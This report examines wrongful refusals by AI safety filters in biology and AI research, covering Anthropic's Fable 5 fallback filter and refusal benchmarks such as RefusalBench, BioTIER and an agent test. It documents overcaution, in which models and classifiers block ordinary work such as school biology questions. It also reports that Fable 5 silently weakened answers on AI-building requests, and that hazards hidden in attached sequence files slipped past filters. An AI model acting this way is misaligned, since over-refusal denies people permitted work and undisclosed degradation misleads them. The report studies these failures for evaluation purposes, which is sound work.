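# Wrongful refusals by AI models in biology and AI research: what they cost, how to report them, and who should pay

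## How safety filters come to block legitimate research

Companies put safety filters on the large AI models they offer to the public to prevent people from building biological weapons, running cyberattacks or copying the models. The filters also stop people with none of those aims. On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, a technology writer asked it "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to a weaker model. The writer described the episode in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* and said the same question got a normal answer later that week.

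That answer didn't matter much. But the same filter also stops a virologist planning a vaccine experiment, and in that case the provider may well have intended the block. Whether a block is a mistake depends on what the provider wanted the filter to do.

### Refusals, blocks and fallbacks

A model refusal comes from the main model, which is trained to decline requests that look harmful. A classifier block comes from the safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and stops those that seem to fall in a restricted area, whatever the main model would have answered. Anthropic's 2025 filters monitored both the model's inputs and its outputs, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. A filter of this design can block an answer after the model has begun writing it, which is called a mid-stream refusal.

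The two layers, the model's own refusals and the classifiers around it, can behave quite differently. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the OpenAI model occasionally gave potentially hazardous biological information when the safeguards on OpenAI's API (the interface through which developers connect their own software to the model) were switched off. Scientists are more affected by the opposite case, in which the model would answer a harmless request but a classifier blocks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports fewer needless refusals than with earlier models. However, the safety evaluations in that part of the document tested the model without the filters around it, so they don't show how often a classifier stops a harmless request.

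After a classifier blocks a request, the provider can return nothing or use a fallback, which means passing the request to another, usually less capable, model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent flagged requests to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. It argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal, which is probably true for most questions. How well the fallback works for users depends on which product they use. In Anthropic's own apps the switch was automatic, but in Claude Code, its programming tool, the notice appeared in a separate log entry instead of the answer, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Somebody running a long analysis could easily miss it. Developers who connect through the API have to set up the fallback themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's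 product page for the successor model of November 2026.

In biology, users were told about the switch from the start. But Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first gave weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models without telling users.

### How a classifier draws its line

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) outlines the process. Staff write a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, to separate content the model may handle from content it may not. They develop training examples from the rules and train the classifier on those examples. Then they test whether the classifier still flags dangerous material and lets harmless material through.

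The classifier uses a pattern learned from examples, not the written rules themselves, so it can get a case wrong even when the rule is clear. Typically, it gives each exchange a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which exchanges are blocked. Lowering the threshold blocks more weapons requests, but also more homework questions. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some dangerous ones, no threshold avoids both kinds of error, and the only real improvement comes from a classifier that is better at telling the two apart.

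Some errors have nothing to do with the subject of the request. In 2025 Anthropic warned developers that encoded data, including git commit hashes (the strings of letters and digits that label versions of software), could trigger its filters because it resembles attempts to disguise a request. Other errors come from material the user never typed. In *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, DeepLearning.AI described the cybersecurity filter on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model. A probe, which takes little compute, reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text) on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for a closer look. The checks cover everything the main model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so a harmless question can trigger a fallback because of a document in the same folder.

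Anthropic sorts biology requests into four bands: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use (work whose methods or results could serve both good and harmful ends) and clearly harmful. It blocks the last two, and it also chooses to block some of the very likely benign requests "out of an abundance of caution". It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. One reason for the margin is that capable attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a filter that blocked only the last two bands would miss the disguised ones.

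A small calculation gives a feel for how wide the margin might reasonably be. Let p be the chance that a given request belongs to a weapons effort, H the harm that a block would then prevent, and C the cost of blocking an honest user. Blocking does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C / (C + H).

If H is a million times C, the threshold for p is about one in a million, and a provider that believed those figures would block a request even if nearly everyone who sent it was honest. The figures are guesses. H should include only harm that the block prevents, so it is smaller if the attacker can get the same help from another model or a textbook. C is also smaller when there is a good fallback, because the honest user loses only the difference between the two answers. By this calculation, a provider that improves its fallback can justify blocking more requests.

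### Why biology is hard to sort

Dangerous biology often looks like useful biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both examples are Anthropic's, and in both, a filter that looks for dangerous organisms or toxic compounds would flag the work that led to the medicine. Similarly, several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it against migraine.

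The text of a request may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. In one case, the classifier had blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, on a virus that already circulates in nature. Such research can lead to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic was worried about the content of the requests and about the plan for a military institute to carry out the work.

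Anthropic called the users working scientists, did not claim to know their aims, and said it was not asserting any intent to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* gave this uncertainty as part of the reason it withheld names, countries and the agents involved. Anthropic still closed the accounts. The scientists had bypassed the controls that keep users in certain countries off its models, and the company cited that breach as its ground in the two cases about venoms and toxins. It could therefore close the accounts without anyone deciding whether the research was legitimate.

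Of the five projects, the classifier let through a grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and it interfered little with the two toxin projects. Anthropic said it intended the result for the toxin projects, because it had built the classifier to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, and these projects concerned new compounds with possible medical uses. The company concluded that in highly technical dual-use work, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants evidence about the account and the institution as well. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, also highlights this point.

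This is one company's reading of its own logs, and outsiders cannot check how it interpreted the science because it named nobody. Its admission of uncertainty is still credible, if only because the admission does not help the company. Anthropic also reported that it searched 30 days of activity it associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were harmless civilian science, even though the company had picked out this group for suspicion. A filter applied to the general public has to find harmful work that is far rarer.

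Scientists themselves may not know what their research is for. Anthropic gave the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons while most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Their honest answers about the purpose of their work would not have helped a filter.

### False positives and intended blocks

"Wrongful refusal" can mean two things, and arguments about how often it happens tend to go wrong when people mix them up. A false positive is a block on a request that the provider meant to allow, such as a patient's question about what a cholesterol result means. An intended block on a legitimate user follows the provider's rules but still stops someone whose purpose is lawful and beneficial. For example, a virologist working on a vaccine may get a weaker model instead of Fable 5, and lose as much time as they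 would to a false positive.

Deliberate blocks and mistaken ones are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Anthropic said that it "intentionally" launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and in the same passage it called the resulting blocks on legitimate users false positives. It also uses the term for requests in the safety margin, although it put the margin there on purpose. Strictly speaking, the June filter did what Anthropic had set it up to do when it blocked "What is protein?" A workable test for a mistaken block is whether the provider would want the request to go through if its classifier were good enough to recognise it. Anthropic would want the protein question to go through, but at present it would not want the general model to answer virology requests.

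On 7 August 2026 Anthropic updated the filter and reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published when the next version launched a few weeks later, says more narrowly that the filter fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medical questions. These are different quantities, but both could be right if most fallbacks had come from people asking about symptoms and schoolwork, which seems likely enough for a product with a mass audience. The narrower description is more useful to working biologists, because the August announcement says that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

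So a virology group could find that every one of its requests falls back while the provider truthfully reports that false positives have nearly vanished, because the figure doesn't include blocks the provider intended. The provider may not be leaving these out to mislead anyone. To count intended blocks on legitimate users, it would have to know which people sending dual-use requests are legitimate, and it says it cannot tell that from the text. But the group's loss is still real, and a rate that leaves it out is a poor measure of how filters affect research.

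### From narrow filters to a broad one

The filters of 2025 were meant to be narrow. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic turned on protections to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, Anthropic said the filters were not intended to block general scientific discussion or educational content, but conceded that they sometimes caught legitimate requests.

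OpenAI reasoned in much the same way in 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, and then the reasoning version of GPT-5, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a level in its safety framework that triggers extra safeguards. Both times, the company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By June 2026 Anthropic thought a narrow filter was no longer enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups doing high-risk research and because the models had become much better at real scientific work. The earlier filters had been aimed mostly at novices. Anthropic cited a test with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a simple virus that gene therapies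 use to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's strongest models beat advanced systems built specially for work on proteins, even though they had not been trained for the task. The same skill could in principle help someone design a dangerous virus.

Fable 5 therefore launched on 9 June 2026 with a filter that sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The company said that its filters triggered, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users and subjects, most of them unrelated to biology, so the filters could still block almost all of a biologist's requests.

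For the update of 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Everyday health questions, educational biology and more clinical tasks now went through. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which had no biology fallback of its own because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that field. This helped even the virologist, whose blocked requests now went to a better model.

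In December 2026, many biology queries on Fable 5.2 still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic told teams whose legitimate work suffered to apply for verification. Approved teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser filters, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The public evidence on the other large providers is thinner, and the clearest of it concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI put all three GPT-5.6 models in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious, over a wider range of dual-use topics, for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people could therefore ask the same question and get different answers because of their history. Anthropic's fallback does not do this, at least as Anthropic describes it.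 OpenAI has also built a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and safeguards mainly by controlling who can use it.

### The case for blocking broadly

Anthropic's first defence of the June filter is that holding Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise would have delayed it for everyone by "weeks or months". This argument is better than it may sound to a frustrated biologist, who would have been using Opus 4.8 in June anyway if Anthropic had waited. Compared with a delay, the broad filter left biologists almost no worse off and gave programmers, lawyers and physicists a stronger model sooner.

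The rest of the defence is that a false alarm wastes someone's afternoon, while a missed request could help someone build a biological weapon and contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere. The company also cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such worry is common outside the AI companies too. In an Institute for Security and Technology poll of over a hundred national security specialists, reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. However, the poll measures opinion, and the assessments of Fable 5 are Anthropic's own.

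There is also some evidence that blocking helps. In one of the September cases, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a dangerous animal virus with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked that material, so the researcher used only the weakest models. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

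The argument from time justifies a crude filter only until a better one can be built, and by August Anthropic had built one that was good enough for patients and students. It is a much weaker justification for the continuing block on professional virology and drug development, which the company keeps in place because it considers the work dual-use. That block has to be justified by the danger of missing a harmful request, and that danger has to be weighed against the treatments that are delayed or never developed because the people working on them had the weaker model.

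## Measuring how often biology requests are wrongly refused

Weighing missed weapons requests against delayed research requires knowing how often models refuse legitimate requests. Several groups tried to measure this in 2026. Their refusal rates for harmless biology requests range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the test. Some of this variation reflects large differences in how companies protect their models. Much of it comes from what each group counted as a legitimate request, and some from what it counted as a refusal.

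### What a fair test needs

A test for wrongful refusals needs both requests that a model ought to answer and requests that it ought to refuse. With only the first kind, a model with no safeguards at all would get a perfect score. The two sets should be as similar as possible except in how dangerous the requests are. If the harmless requests were short questions about plants and the dangerous ones were long requests for laboratory protocols, a filter that reacted only to length would score very well.

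Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *RefusalBench* by writing their prompts in triples, with the same protein-design task for three different targets. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein; to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium; or to a bacterial toxin on the US list of select agents (pathogens and toxins under special federal control). The team took the targets from public databases and used fixed rules to sort them into benign, borderline and dual-use groups. They also checked that prompts in the three groups had similar lengths and that no technical term appeared in only one group. The 47 triples make 141 prompts and cover eight kinds of work, from predicting a protein's structure to designing enzymes.

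The same model can answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time, so a test has to try each prompt several times. Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to each of 19 models five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. This produced more than 13,000 replies, too many for people to grade, so language models graded them. No grader judged a model from its own company, and each reply got the label that the majority of graders chose. The labels were full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model changes the subject or answers a narrower question), direct refusal and no usable reply.

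The team also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim and no research justification, which any sound model should refuse. Seven of the 19 models refused them every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Those three also refuse almost no harmless requests, but this isn't evidence of good judgement, because they almost never refuse harmful ones either.

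### What RefusalBench found

People are most likely to quote this study for its range of overall refusal rates in May 2026, from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are not false positive rates, because two thirds of the prompts concern borderline or dual-use targets, and a provider may well want its model to refuse some of those. The rates on the benign prompts alone are quite different.

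Refusal rates in RefusalBench, in percent of replies:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Openly harmful set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
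| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 20.7 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 48.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 89.3 |
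| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Of the 19 models, three refused benign prompts more than half the time, three about a third of the time, and thirteen 6% of the time or less. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than borderline ones, which is hard to explain as caution.

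The benign column is close to a false positive rate for requests involving protein design on human proteins, though it may include some blocks that the provider intended. Anthropic now lists molecular design among the subjects it deliberately blocks on Fable 5. If it had a similar policy for Opus 4.7 in May, part of that model's 76.6% was due to policy rather than error.

On benign targets, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. This suggests a filter that responds to how directly someone could use the output, though Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a reaction to keywords. They estimated that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others, but with only four Claude models in the sample, the uncertainty ranges from about 6 to 78 times. Nearly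 all the Claude refusals were labelled "safety policy", which the team took as a sign of a filter outside the model. They are probably right, but the label is weak evidence, because under the grading rules any reply that a filter had stopped received it automatically.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, and let through none that its predecessors had usually refused. The team calls this a step backwards, since the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt and the newer one could not do better on those. That seems fair for the prompts tested. But Anthropic may have tightened the filter against disguised requests, and RefusalBench includes none, so it could not detect an improvement there.

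### Youden's J

An overall refusal rate rewards a model for refusing everything. Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical diagnosis, corrects for this by subtracting one rate from another:

J = true refusal rate − false refusal rate.

J is the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts that it refuses. A model that refused at random would score 0, and one that made no mistakes would score 1. With the dual-use prompts as a proxy for dangerous ones, Grok 4.20 scores 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the best in the group. Kimi K2.6 scores 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038, hardly better than Llama, which refuses almost nothing and scores 0.004.

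J gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. A provider that thinks missing a weapons request is a million times worse than blocking a scientist would reject that weighting and prefer Opus 4.7, which caught every dual-use prompt, to Grok, which missed nearly a fifth of them.

J also depends on which prompts are used for its first term. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench are framed as legitimate research, and designing a protein that binds a toxin might be the first step towards an antidote. A model that refuses this prompt gets a higher J but obstructs a toxicologist's work. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated a second version that uses the 15 openly harmful prompts instead. On this version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and Nemotron from 0.064 to 0.889, while GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. The team prefers the first version because it is the harder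 test. The second seems more useful to a laboratory choosing a model, since it does not count help with dual-use research as a failure. Anyone who quotes a J should say which prompts were used to calculate it.

Neither version counts partial or evasive answers, which made up about 18% of all replies to benign prompts, compared with 20% for refusals. Some of these answers will have hindered a scientist as much as a refusal would.

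### BioTIER and the case for refusing little

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioTIER* that models should withhold very little biological knowledge. The biomedical literature runs to tens of millions of articles, and only a tiny fraction deals with topics such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or engineering one that could cause a pandemic. In their view, if developers agreed on what belongs in that fraction, models could reliably refuse requests for it and leave nearly everything else open.

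The team, most of it at SecureBio, turned this into three sets of prompts. The first has 249 prompts about the most dangerous material, which developers should remove from training data and withhold from everyone except a few specially vetted security researchers. The second has 149 prompts about dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering, which models should refuse to the public but answer for verified scientists. The remaining 144 prompts cover ordinary biology and harmless questions close to the dangerous material. Every model should answer these for anyone. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. The team then ran all 542 prompts ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers.

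Refusal rates on the first two sets combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the set that every model should answer, most models answered more than 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of Anthropic's other strongly protected models answered between 86% and 90%. These models' refusals clustered in the questions close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the models misjudge borderline questions rather than avoid biology in general. But under their own rules those questions "should never be refused", so the refusals are still false positives.

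SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode" for most models. That is a reasonable reading for false positives, but it leaves out cases where a safeguard blocks legitimate users as intended, because BioTIER scores a refusal in the dual-use set as correct for any unverified user.

There is fairly good evidence that a developer can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing noticeably more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. BioTIER also found that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.2% of the prompts that models should refuse when they come from the public. An attacker can use that model instead, which reduces the benefit of extra strictness elsewhere. How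 much depends on the quality of the answers, but BioTIER records only whether a model gave one. It also tests only single questions in English, without follow-ups or tools.

Grok 4.20's refusal rates were similar in the two benchmarks, at no more than about 5% of harmless prompts in either. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts in RefusalBench but at most about 2% in BioTIER. The subject matter can explain this gap, since RefusalBench's prompts ask for working protein designs, while many of BioTIER's harmless prompts ask about concepts or widely known facts.

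It doesn't explain Kimi K2.6's results as easily. In BioTIER, the model answered nearly all the harmless prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous and dual-use ones, but in RefusalBench it refused nearly every prompt. Perhaps the two teams used services with different filters, or one of the tests counted a technical fault as a refusal. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 94.6% at the top of RefusalBench's range deserves little weight.

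Most models score between about 98% and 100% on BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts, a difference of only about three prompts. These prompts are therefore good for identifying a badly overcautious model but poor for ranking the rest.

### Tests on agents

Neither of these benchmarks covers agents, which read files, run software and work through many steps by themselves. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in July with 61 routine tasks and 46 concealed threats. The routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, much as antivenom developers do. The concealed threats are fictional and look ordinary. One asks for help producing a protein, and only an agent that examines the attached sequence file will notice that the protein is toxic.

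The team tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files, and ran every task three times on each. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed threats. Classifiers caused most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the provider's classifier blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

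Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed threats. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the surface of a request and miss the biology, but the design of the test made this result likely. The team filled the routine tasks with words like "pathogen" and kept such words out of the threats, so any filter with some sensitivity to wording would refuse the routine tasks more often. The result does show that hiding the hazard in a data file defeats many current filters, but it does not establish whether those filters stop honest scientists more often than attackers in everyday use. The team also cites the strong correlation (0.91) between the two refusal rates across the 16 combinations, but such a correlation would also appear if some companies chose stricter settings than others.

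The team says that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that each developer may set its own limit, so the refusal rates on these tasks are not false positive rates either. About a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result and were counted as unblocked, so the true refusal rates may be a little higher. Outsiders can inspect only two example tasks because the team restricts access to the rest for security reasons.

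In a second version of the test, the agent had to judge whether to accept each task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, up from 13%. The team sees promise in letting models reason about the biology, but the gain is small, and in one harness GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks when judging them. Telling a model to look for danger may make it more likely to see danger in routine tasks as well as in threats.

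LatchBio, the biology software company that helped to build the benchmark, later reported a more encouraging result. The current version of xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that refused more than half of the threats and answered more than half of the routine tasks, whichever harness it used. Almost all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning. For example, it would help to neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one. However, a model could meet this standard and still refuse almost half of the routine tasks, and earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did much worse.

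### Fable 5 before and after the August update

The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small test from June 2026. An unnamed tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and put them to Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code. The system blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120 through the same software.

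| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% means little by itself because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. In the four subjects with any blocks, the rate was 72%. The result for high-school biology is strong despite the small sample. If each question had an independent chance of being blocked, the blocking of all 15 would put that chance above roughly 80%. The evidence is weaker for the tester's claim that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the filter had blocked both at the same rate, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance that all four questions that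 got through were about virology.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported a similar result that month, with Fable 5 refusing nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. But the exam test found no refusals in computer security, probably because the exam asks for textbook knowledge, while Vals AI asked for practical work.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 120 questions since Anthropic loosened the filter in August. A rerun would be an easy way to check the company's claim of about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, since the tester released the questions and scripts. The closest thing to a repeat is a much larger test of professional work by LatchBio, which ran Fable 5.1 10,552 times across its own benchmarks when the model came out a few weeks after the update. The model refused all the long tasks and nearly all of those on therapeutics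 and biosecurity. It answered seven of the 100 tasks in one set.

Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist drugs, as expected from Anthropic's rules. It also refused some tasks that seem far less risky, such as working out how a patient's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused work on zebrafish, mice and other model organisms, and seldom refused to write analysis software. The update could still have been a large improvement for patients and students, but it seems to have left most of the problem in place for professional biologists, as Anthropic had said it would.

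### How these tests mislead

Few scientists would send most of these prompts. Exam questions are the clearest example, but RefusalBench also uses filled-in templates that request a whole design protocol in one message, whereas a working protein designer might have half-finished data and one specific question. A laboratory that wants a figure for its own use would do better to resend a sample of its staff's actual requests.

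Repeating a prompt does not fix a narrow choice of prompts. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, give an unusually candid example. They built a program that checks an AI system's plans for editing a genome and then allows each plan, flags it for review or refuses it. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans. When a test of n independent cases produces no refusals, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

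1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 288, this gives a limit of 1.03%. But all 288 plans came from three templates. If only the templates count as independent, n is 3 and the limit rises to 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures, and the right limit presumably lies between them. Both figures cover only outright refusals, but research can also be delayed when a plan has to wait for a reviewer.

RefusalBench has the same problem, though it is less severe. The published margin for Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign prompts, 70.8% to 81.6%, was calculated as if the 235 replies were independent. But they came from only 47 prompts, and Anthropic's models' replies to the same prompt nearly always agreed. Counting each prompt once widens the margin to roughly 63% to 86%.

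Automated graders also make mistakes. In a follow-up to the main study, Weidener and colleagues found that one of their three graders had labelled 58% of the replies it assessed as unresponsive, including long technical answers. This made DeepSeek R1 appear to refuse 93% of prompts in the runs without the standing instruction to the model. The figure fell to 15% when the team stopped counting "unresponsive" as a refusal. The paper also defines a strict refusal inconsistently. This makes little difference for most models, but R1's refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in one place and 11.9% in another.

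Fallbacks make refusals even harder to count, because a tester who looks only at the final text may not notice that a weaker model wrote it. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks, and the company included those answers in the model's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic scored blocked tasks as zero on one of its benchmarks for Fable 5.1 and used the weaker model's answers on others. Tests should record which model wrote each answer.

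The people who build these tests also have interests. All five members of the RefusalBench team work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, who helped lead the agent study, describing his daily work with these models as "one of frustration". A company that sells software to biologists gains when models refuse less. SecureBio exists to reduce biological risk, and several AI companies helped pay for the development of BioTIER, though the team says its funders had no say in the design. There is no sign that anyone skewed the results. Interests are more likely to affect the choice of prompts, and both groups chose prompts that suit their outlook. LatchBio and its partners picked legitimate tasks that sound dangerous, while SecureBio's rules treat refusing to help the public with dual-use research as correct.

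Even accurate results go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, only weeks after the first round. Besides the jump in Gemini's refusals, the refusal rate on prompts that models should refuse fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. Only Claude Opus 4.8's results stayed the same. The model names had not changed, so users would have had no warning. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker of refusal rates for this reason. Any reported refusal rate needs the test date as well as the model name.

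### When a refusal stops the whole run

All of these rates count single prompts or single tasks. An automated pipeline may call a model dozens of times to predict a structure, design a sequence and check the result, for example, and a refusal at any step can end the run. If each of n steps has an independent probability r of being refused, the probability of finishing is (1 − r)^n. At 3% per step, which was Grok 4.20's rate on benign prompts, a 20-step pipeline would finish 54% of the time. In practice, the steps of a project share a subject, so their refusals are not independent, and some projects will finish without trouble while others will fail repeatedly. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of automated protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

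Outside the biosecurity tasks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals in LatchBio's tests came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens (pieces of words). In 40% of these cases it had opened a file in a format common for single-cell data, so the file's contents may have set off the filter. Refusal rates also varied with the harness. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, while Opus 5 generally refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi outside the biosecurity tasks. A rate measured in one harness may therefore be badly wrong for a laboratory that uses another.

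LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that a block does not destroy the work already done. In the June exam test, Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer. When one agent directs several others without a fallback, one such error can halt the session that started them.

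## Measuring how often AI research is wrongly refused

Biology has several public tests of wrongful refusals, but nobody seems to have published one for AI research. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's estimate for its own traffic, a small internal test and users' anecdotes. It is also harder to judge whether a refusal was wrong in AI research than in biology, because the restrictions on AI research protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

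### What the restrictions cover

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists two categories of classifier block that mainly affect people who work on AI. The category "frontier_llm" covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model. The category "reasoning_extraction" covers requests for the reply to include the internal reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

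Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives examples of the work that the frontier category targets: pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads training over many chips) and machine-learning chip design. Anthropic describes the target as narrow and says the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but acknowledges in its developer guide that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it.

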